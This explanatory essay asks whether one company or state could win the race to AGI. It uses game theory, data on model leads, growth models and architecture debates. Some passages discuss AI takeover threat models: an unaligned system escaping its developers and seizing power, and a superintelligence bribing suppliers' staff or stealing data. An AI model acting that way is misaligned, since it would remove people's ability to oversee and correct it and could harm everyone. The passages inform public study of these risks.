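# Can the race to AGI be won by one actor, or only survived by agreement?

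## The race to AGI and the claim that no one can win it alone

The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the competition among a few technology companies, and between the United States and China, to be first to build AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Some participants and officials think that a responsible actor has to win it. Others think that no single system, company or state can win, and that people will get through the period only by acting together. No single author seems to have put this second view in exactly those words. It combines arguments that several writers make separately, and not all of those arguments are compatible.

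### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ, which affects who can say that the race is over. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), each chose their own definition. Most of these definitions included human-level ability or better across a general range of tasks, with some autonomy.

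In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's leaders and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, spoke openly of AGI's arrival, yet the race continued. If these executives were right, reaching AGI first settled very little, which suggests that the prize people have in mind comes later.

The step beyond AGI is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The route most writers have in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. Goertzel recounts in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that the mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. A partial version already exists. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than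 80% of the code that the company merges into its systems. In the full version, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarizes a November essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that today's AI cannot do this but may be able to before long. He called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to attempt.

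A frontier developer is a company or state programme that builds AI systems among the most capable of their time. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop or correct it. Estimates of that danger vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

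The Trump administration says "SI", for superintelligence, where nearly everyone else says AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains. An American official who promises leadership in "SI" may mean only better chatbots and drones.

### Who is racing, and for what

Among the companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in the lead, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also competing. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026). That is about one a week, though the rate was two a week in the last six weeks of the period.

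Observers disagree about who leads the race. In a newsletter scoreboard of 26 November in *AI*, Parekh (2026) rated Anthropic and OpenAI level on model score and nearly level on value, at about $1.2 trillion and $1.25 trillion, and called the frontier a two-horse race. Eight days later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, also saw two leaders but described OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap" (having to sell shares at a lower valuation than before), which seems to leave Google as Anthropic's rival. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model but kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5. The gaps are small in any case. According to Amodei, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei is competing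 in the race, so his figures aren't neutral, but they fit the disagreement over who leads.

First of all, the companies stand to gain money. Goldman Sachs, which leads Anthropic's share sale, forecasts annual revenue of $636 billion for the company by 2030, according to Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, citing The Economist. William Blair, an investment bank with no part in the sale, expects $414 billion, and OpenAI has told investors to expect $446 billion for itself. Forecasts of hundreds of billions for both companies imply that one can "win" commercially with its rivals still in business.

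The prize in the race between states is harder to share. Some believe that the first country to build AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to dominate all its rivals if it chose to. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended racing for AGI with a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters".

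The same two governments are also talking. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported their agreement to start talks in September. By 10 November, Bessent expected the talks to cover methods for testing models before release, and both sides had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bessent promised continued competition in the same speech. It is also unclear what the two countries are racing towards. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre distinguished five separate "races" between them in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025.

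The race between companies and the race between states differ in who can restrain them. The American government could bind both OpenAI and Anthropic with one law, but no authority stands above Washington and Beijing. Rendall and colleagues argue that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners on safety, but that it is much harder to apply beyond the borders of a sovereign state. Political arguments often conflate the two races. Bessent used the race between states as a reason not to restrain the race between companies when he said, "We can't pause, because the Chinese won't pause."

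### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

People use terms from game theory to argue about whether the racers could stop. Suppose two cafés on the same street each choose whether to close at six or stay open until ten. A payoff is what a player gets from a given combination of choices, which here is a café's daily profit.

| One café's choice | Rival closes at six | Rival stays open until ten |
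|---|---|---|
| Close at six | 100 | 70 |
| Stay open until ten | 120 | 85 |

A best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the rival closes at six, staying open brings 120 instead of 100. If the rival stays open, staying open brings 85 instead of 70. So each owner stays open late whatever the other does. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Both owners would rather have 100 than 85, but that requires both to close at six. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

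The game changes if few people will walk down a dark street for a single lit café, so that a café open late by itself earns 95 instead of 120. Each owner now does best by closing early if the other closes early, and still does best by staying open if the other stays open. There are now two equilibria, even though the owners are no nicer than before, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Much of the dispute about AGI is over which of these two payoff tables describes the race.

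In symbols, a pair of strategies $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ is an equilibrium if, for each player $i$ with rival $j$ and for every alternative $\sigma_i'$,

$$V_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_j) \le V_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_j),$$

where $V_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, apply a stricter version to AI companies. They require the condition to hold after every possible history of the contest, so that no firm's strategy rests on a threat it would not want to carry out.

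### Two claims in one

The claim that no one can win alone contains two propositions:

- (a) No single architecture can win the race to AGI.
- (b) People can survive the race only collectively.

"Architecture" can mean the design of an AI system, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, or it can mean one actor's whole programme, which is its models, staff, data centres, money and political backing. The leading companies could all settle on the same design without any of them beating the others, and one company could beat the rest using a mix of designs. Evidence for (a) in the technical sense is therefore not evidence for it in the institutional sense, or vice versa.

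Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked on AGI for decades, comes closest to stating the whole claim, and he illustrates the problem. He writes that "no country is big enough to encompass AGI", which rules out an institutional winner. But in the same essay he recommends one particular technical architecture as the strongest available bet against catastrophe. It is his own. His Hyperon framework combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, and he wants to run it on a global network of machines with no central owner. So he denies that any one institution can win, while backing one design. (He does admit to having a horse in the race.)

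Neither (a) nor (b) entails the other. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that AI capabilities "can potentially be copied, stolen, or independently rediscovered", which could prevent any company or state from winning. If the systems also turned out to be easy to control, rivals could trade the lead for decades, as carmakers do, with no agreement and no disaster. Then (a) would be true and (b) false. It is also possible that no one wins and no one survives, because the contestants agree to slow down but still never learn to control what they are building. Under (b), cooperation is necessary for survival but may not be sufficient.

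(b) does not imply (a) either. Rendall and colleagues write that "at most one party could win", which leaves room for one. They allow that a state with superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over the rest, but they also think the superintelligence might escape its makers' control and end up on top itself. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state has a 60% chance of finishing first, and that whoever finishes first has a 30% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, with catastrophe for everyone. The state then wins safely 42% of the time, its rival wins safely 28% of the time, and everyone loses 30% of the time. One actor could win this race, though most people would consider it far too dangerous to run.

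The step from (a) to (b) holds only if the contestants keep racing even though none of them can win, the racing raises the risk for everybody, and no one can shield themselves alone. The first condition needs explaining, since people do not usually run races they cannot win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that waiting loses its value when coming second is costly. A catastrophe would hit the leader and the laggard alike, so it cancels out when each racer compares moving now with moving later. On this account, fear of a rival's victory is enough to drive the race, even if that victory would be temporary or is impossible.

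### Four answers

*The Tragedy of Productivity* concedes that an actor who expects to win may rationally prefer racing to sharing. In the best-known argument for racing, such a victory would also be good for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, because it could then "cash in" part of a healthy lead on alignment work. As Rendall and colleagues summarise him, Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This plan requires one actor to win and leaves everyone else's survival dependent on that actor.

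Fudenberg and Koh examine whether rivals could restrain each other without an agreement. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, much as in the second version of the café game, and when the risk is high only restraint is. But restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress from each other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could also push states towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

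Those who doubt that self-interest will be enough want an explicit agreement. The philosopher William MacAskill is one of them. Rendall and colleagues list his 2026 proposal for a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion among the calls for international restrictions. In Goertzel's account, Anthropic says a credible pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Amodei's position is hard to classify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he accepts that a "sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI, and he wants American law to slow them down. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that in the same essay he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first.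 He wants binding rules for the companies and victory over rival states, and these aims are consistent as long as the race between companies stays separate from the race between states.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a China locked in a race to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see no public sign that China is bent on getting there first, and they point out that the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China, which is strange behaviour in an all-out race. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, a commentary in the state-run *Beijing Review*, 梁 (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without their rivalry hardening into domination or permanent confrontation. A Chinese state magazine has obvious reasons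 to prefer that framing, so the commentary is weak evidence of what Beijing is doing. The objection also applies only to states, since OpenAI and Anthropic are plainly competing whatever China does. Rendall and colleagues warn, too, that China could feel compelled to race if enough Americans insist that it already is.

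## What winning would mean and whether a lead could last

People who talk about winning the race to AGI mean at least three things. Some mean reaching AGI first, which by looser definitions had already happened by September 2026 without ending the race. Others mean a lasting economic lead, in which one company or country takes the largest share of the income from AI and its rivals split the rest. Still others mean a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a level of technological and other advantages that would let an actor "achieve complete world domination".

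*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race needs a clear finish line and that only a decisive strategic advantage provides one. Countries do not race for GDP, because no country reaches a point where it has won. If AI gives nobody the power to dominate, a country that comes second can catch up later.

If the holder of a decisive strategic advantage uses it and nobody can undo the result, the world becomes what Bostrom calls a singleton, an order with one top decision-maker that no one can effectively challenge. The decision-maker could be a government, a dictator or an AI system. It could also be a world authority that countries set up by treaty, so a singleton doesn't have to come out of a race.

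### The argument for a permanent winner

The argument that the first to AGI wins for good has five premises:

1. AGI speeds up AI research.
2. The leader pulls away before its rivals catch up.
3. The rivals cannot copy, steal or block the advance.
4. The leader quickly turns its capability into power.
5. The leader stays in control of its own system.

All five have to be true for the conclusion to hold. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a chance of about 33%.

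### How long leads last today

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay at the top, a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

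Those figures count models, so they probably exaggerate how often one company overtakes another. Epoch also keeps a list of record-setting reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), which begins with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. In two of those four changes at the top, OpenAI replaced its own model.

The gaps in score are small too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Astra's two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. That lead is also within the likely error, since Epoch's 90% confidence interval for o1 spans almost three points. On software engineering, arguably the skill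 that matters most for speeding up AI research, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run, are not far behind either. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, up from three in Epoch's estimate of October 2025. The average gap they report is eight points, which would take almost seven months to close at 14 points a year, so the conversion between points and months is rough. The lag is longer in cyber capabilities. Epoch found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

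Amodei's figure of six to twelve months for Chinese models is the longest of these estimates. All of them reveal little about unreleased models, and a company could be further ahead than its products suggest.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose that capability doubles every $d$ months for everyone, and that the follower is $L$ months behind the leader. At time $t$ the leader's capability is proportional to $2^{t/d}$. The follower is where the leader was $L$ months ago, at $2^{(t-L)/d}$. The ratio between them is

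$$\frac{2^{t/d}}{2^{(t-L)/d}} = 2^{L/d}.$$

A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as the follower if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

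The formula no longer contains the time $t$, so if the doubling time and the lead both stay the same, the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's stays constant however long the race lasts. To be a thousand times as capable as its rival, the leader would need to be about ten doublings ahead. If capability doubles every four months, which is roughly today's pace, that is a 40-month lead, and nobody has one that long.

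The argument depends mostly on the premise that AGI speeds up AI research, because that speed-up would shorten the doubling time. Without it, a lead of a few months stays at a factor of two or three. Rivals then have time to copy whatever the leader does, and the leader has little extra capability to turn into power.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks. They also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down.

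There are signs of the mechanism at work. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and Epoch found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. But that measures how much the researchers use agents, not how much faster they make discoveries. Monthly doubling also can't last long, because it would multiply usage by 4,096 in a year, while the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch measured.

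The results don't yet show a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, but links it to reasoning models and to companies' growing use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Since September 2024 the top score has risen at a steady rate. If AI had been making AI research increasingly fast over those two years, the rise should have started to accelerate, unless the research was also getting harder at about the same rate. A speed-up that began only recently wouldn't show in the scores yet.

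It is also unclear how far a feedback loop could go. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Better algorithms might avoid this limit, since each system could find more efficient ways to train the next, but those gains could diminish too. If each new model takes months to train, a four-month lead allows one round of self-improvement, perhaps two.

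### Pulling away in a slow takeoff

People often picture a decisive strategic advantage as coming from one AI system that improves itself from human level to far beyond it in days. Many find that implausible and expect a more gradual change, called a slow or soft takeoff. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described it as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". A slow takeoff might seem to imply that many projects would advance together and none would pull far ahead.

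Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's description but argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over. He started from military history, where the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He guessed, while noting that he is no historian, that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. He reasoned that if a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, a lead of three years should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and 0.3 years when it is a hundred times faster.

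No AI developer seems to be three years ahead of its rivals, but 0.3 years is less than four months, which is about how far open-weight models lag.

Kokotajlo also answered the objection that a winner would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In his toy model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use public discoveries plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even if all the others together discover far more. He didn't expect spying to speed up as much as research, because people would still be doing the spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

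He later took the argument back. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he says he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The distance represents the lead in ideas, and it grows this way if every project hoards everything. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, it's as if a strong wind provided most of the acceleration for both cars. The distance then grows a little, while the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

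This means that the lead may not stay the same as a reader moves right across the table of ratios. Suppose the doubling time falls from four months to one. If each project's speed-up comes from its own discoveries, a four-month lead remains four months and the ratio rises from 2 to 16. If the speed-up comes from discoveries that everybody can use at once, the lead shrinks to one month and the ratio stays at 2. Kokotajlo concludes that a leader who contributes only a small part of general progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead through a soft takeoff as to extend a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

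He did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thinks a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still gain a decisive strategic advantage. So a lot depends on how much of the research one company does and keeps to itself. The rise in the open-weight lag from three months to four is, at most, weak evidence that companies are sharing less of their research.

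### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without threatening anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow until the others no longer matter. His conclusions are tentative.

Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times its size if both grow at the same rate. Davidson thinks AGI and robots could change this, because a country could turn output into more workers, who would produce more output, and so on. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. He uses the formula

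$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is initial output and $k$ sets the strength of the feedback. Take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and let $k$ be 0.01 a year, so that they start by growing at 2% and 1%. After 25 years their outputs are 4 and 1.3, a ratio of 3. After 45 years they are 20 and 1.8, a ratio of 11. The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe a limited period.

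Trade weakens the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded among themselves, their bloc would be larger and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already do. Davidson thinks the United States alone could plausibly pass half after AGI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (Eight times 25% is 200%, so he is presumably multiplying the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, from 1:3 to 8:3.)

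No country can make advanced chips alone. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A country that expected its economy to double at least every year might accept that for a short time. A leading bloc would also set a bad precedent for its own members, because once 51 people out of 100 have outgrown the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson is less worried about this, since a shared ideology or a strong government could keep the winners united.

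The objection Davidson does find fairly convincing is that others could copy the leader's technology. OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a graph of how its performance rose with computing time. Customers can train their own models on the answers of one they pay to use, and competitors can take apart a robot or a phone to see how it works. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. In Davidson's example, a superintelligent American system shows German workers how to build better robots in German factories, which leaves the new robots in Germany. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way for this to happen is for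 the United States and its allies to extend their current controls on chip exports.

Some chips get past those controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion in chips. The models aren't secure either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Rivals could also sabotage the leader if they saw an advantage coming.

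Kokotajlo disputed the point about copying in the comments on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if one country's AI systems made progress a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take apart its products, which would be obsolete by then. He also expected spying to get harder, since no human would still know the important secrets. Davidson replied that copying is designing with extra clues, so AI should speed it up at least as much as it speeds up design. Kokotajlo had been picturing followers with no comparable AI, while Davidson had been picturing followers with systems somewhat behind the leader's. Kokotajlo agreed that countries with their own superintelligent workforce might copy almost a hundred times faster. Davidson agreed that a six-month gap could be too much for Germany to overcome if progress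 was fast enough.

So the objection that followers can copy the leader is good when they are a factor of two behind but weak when the gap is a factor of a thousand. The size of the gap depends again on how much AI speeds up AI research.

Even a country that had outgrown the others might not stay ahead. Davidson expects growth to stop when technology reaches its limits, and then the others would catch up. A leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country with 90% of world output might take 90% or more of the energy that doesn't.

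### From capability to power

A ratio of 16 in the table does not make the leader 16 times as powerful. It isn't even clear what "twice as capable" means for an AI system, and points on Epoch's index can't be read as multiples. One way to give the ratio a meaning is to measure effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson estimates that at the fast pace of progress in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues, a six-month lead would give the leader about a million times as much effective compute. That implies a doubling about every nine days. He converts this into perhaps a thousand times as many researchers, much smarter and thinking four times as fast. That would still be an enormous advantage in research, but the researchers would not yet have built anything.

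Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single step in capability would make its owner dominant. If AI systems advance through numbered levels, the owner of a level 30 system may well be able to dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. They also cite Ding and Dafoe, who doubt, based on earlier general-purpose technologies, that AI will quickly bring military dominance. Armies would still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks other states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

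Davidson's arithmetic shows that whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world depends heavily on how fast its physical capital doubles. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. Suppose, generously, that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its factories could double themselves every month, it would end up with $512 trillion and outgrow the rest of the world. But Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion. He has since added that a burst of software progress could come first, which makes faster doubling more plausible, but he still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world.

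Existing firms could slow the leader down further. ASML might ask for a large share of the profits in return for its cooperation, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to get around this, for example by paying ASML's suppliers to supply the leader instead, stealing ASML's data or bribing its staff. He also sees a chance of between 5% and 50% that superintelligent systems would develop tiny self-replicating machines or something similar in under three months. Davidson accepts the 5%. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho object that predictions of this kind often rest only on AI models becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard the technology would be to build. The objection applies to Kokotajlo's scenario, which he supports mainly by pointing out that mobile phones and nuclear weapons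 would once have sounded just as wild.

### Control of the winning system

Everything so far assumes that the leader's AI systems do what the leader wants. The main reason to expect this is that AI progress could help with alignment. More capable systems let researchers study something closer to the real problem, and they could do some of the research themselves. OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to help align more powerful systems, but in 2024 it disbanded the team responsible.

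Keep the Future Human, an essay against building AGI, objects that the racers treat AGI as a technology that "is controllable by the state that develops it". It argues that no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence. That claim is more confident than the evidence allows, since Hadshar's review found it hard to be sure either way.

The fast progress that would make a short lead decisive also makes the leader less likely to stay in control of its AI systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. A leader whose systems double in capability every month may have systems 16 times as capable as those of a rival four months behind, but it has only a month to study each doubling before the next.

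If the leader loses control of its AI system, the system could end up in power. This was one of Kokotajlo's reasons for writing about the subject in 2019. He thought an unaligned AI in the leading project might take over the world, though he did not expect a human group to do so.

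## Whether one AI architecture could prevail

People who say that no single architecture, in the technical sense, can win the race to AGI might mean any of three things:

- No current design is good enough for AGI.
- General capability will come from many systems and companies working together, not from one.
- A world with several kinds of AI is safer than a world with one.

These claims don't depend on each other. Today's designs could all fall short, and a single new design could then beat them. A world with many kinds of AI could be safer even if one kind would win an open contest.

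### Whether current designs are enough

Nearly every leading AI system is a deep neural network, made of many layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units to improve the network's answers. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) argued that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. AGI in that paper means a system that would do any intellectual task faster and better than a person, a high bar that comes close to superintelligence.

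Sublime had four main objections. A network has fixed inputs and outputs, and developers must retrain it from scratch to change them. Training needs an error score that changes smoothly as the connections change, and many tasks have no obvious score of that kind. Networks cannot incorporate hard rules or structured knowledge. Finally, the gains from more training shrink towards zero.

Later results have weakened most of this. A language model that can use tools reaches other programs through text, so fixed inputs and outputs restrict it much less than Sublime expected. It can also write and run code, which consists of hard rules. As for the error score, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how developers now give models coding and mathematics tasks, check the answers automatically and reward the correct ones. A pass or fail doesn't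 change smoothly, but the models learn from it anyway. (So did AlphaGo Zero, one of Sublime's own examples, which learned Go from wins and losses against itself.)

The objection about shrinking gains is more interesting. Sublime defines a function $L$ that compares the range of problems a trained system can handle with the range its training examples cover. $L$ is positive if the system can handle more than it has seen. Sublime then assumes that

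$$\lim_{S_X \to \infty} L = 0,$$

where $S_X$ measures how many training examples there are, and how representative, relative to the complexity of the problem. Repeated rounds of training must therefore stop helping at some point. But $L = 0$ only means that the system handles what its examples cover and nothing more. If the examples cover most skilled human work, a system with $L = 0$ could still be an AGI. The argument gives no reason to think that progress will stop below human level.

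Progress continued in the two and a half years after Sublime's paper. Epoch's index was still rising steadily in September 2026, and the AI publication Transformer found little hard evidence that larger models and more data would soon stop helping.

The criticisms that still hold are mostly about how these systems learn. A learner driver in Florida needs 50 supervised hours for a licence, while the self-driving company Waymo's AI has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Language models stop learning when their training ends, because developers then freeze the connections. Evidence on whether they understand how the world works is mixed. In 2022, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it, though they had never shown it a board. In a later study, models learned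 to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal map of the city contained impossible routes.

Several well-known researchers have left large companies to work on alternatives:

| Researcher | Company | Money raised | What the company is trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | AMI Labs | over $1 billion | Models that predict an abstract summary of what happens next, not every word or pixel |
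| David Silver | Ineffable Intelligence | over $1 billion | Learning by trial and error, with no human examples |
| Yuan Cao | Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million | Language models combined with explicit, rule-based reasoning |

The funding shows that investors take the doubts seriously, but there are few results so far. Unreasonable Labs says its system proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, its answer looked similar, at least to their untrained eyes.

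Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Even if it does, AGI isn't necessarily far off. The essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the discoveries that led to current models, and the last three came within seven years: the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The large companies are also looking for the next discovery. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs.

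Even if critics are right that neural networks are missing an important idea, a single design could still win, and the missing idea could make that more likely. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and cites the human brain as proof that one can exist. If so, whoever finds it might have a design that makes all the current ones obsolete.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems say

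The no-free-lunch theorems look like a more general reason why no design could be best at everything. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. It concerns methods that look for a good solution by trying one candidate after another. For any two such methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where $f$ runs over every possible problem and $d_m$ is the list of scores that a method has found after $m$ different tries. In other words, all methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

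Wolpert proved similar results for learning from examples, and a small case shows why they hold. Suppose a system sees whether a lamp was on or off on Monday and Tuesday and has to guess Wednesday. There are eight possible three-day records, and any rule for guessing, such as "same as Tuesday" or "the opposite of Tuesday", is right in four of them. But real lamps mostly stay as they were, so in practice "same as Tuesday" is right much more often than the others.

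The no-free-lunch theorems give every possible problem equal weight, and almost all possible problems are noise with no pattern. The problems people care about share a lot of structure, so one design could beat every rival on all of them and lose only on problems that nobody has. The theorems also apply to human brains, yet people predict the world better than chance.

DeepMind's AlphaZero is an example of a broadly superior method. In 2017 this one algorithm beat specialised programs at several board games, but it had to train separately for each, so it was a single design rather than a single system that could do everything. The theorems also don't show that one design *will* dominate. Driving a car and writing an article currently require separate models, Waymo's for the first and a language model for the second.

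### Whether AGI needs many systems or many companies

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) expect major scientific breakthroughs to come from diverse teams of AI agents, not from one superintelligent model. They rely partly on Lu Hong and Scott Page's proof that, under certain conditions, a diverse group does better on a hard problem than a group of the best individuals. When one member gets stuck, another with a different approach can continue.

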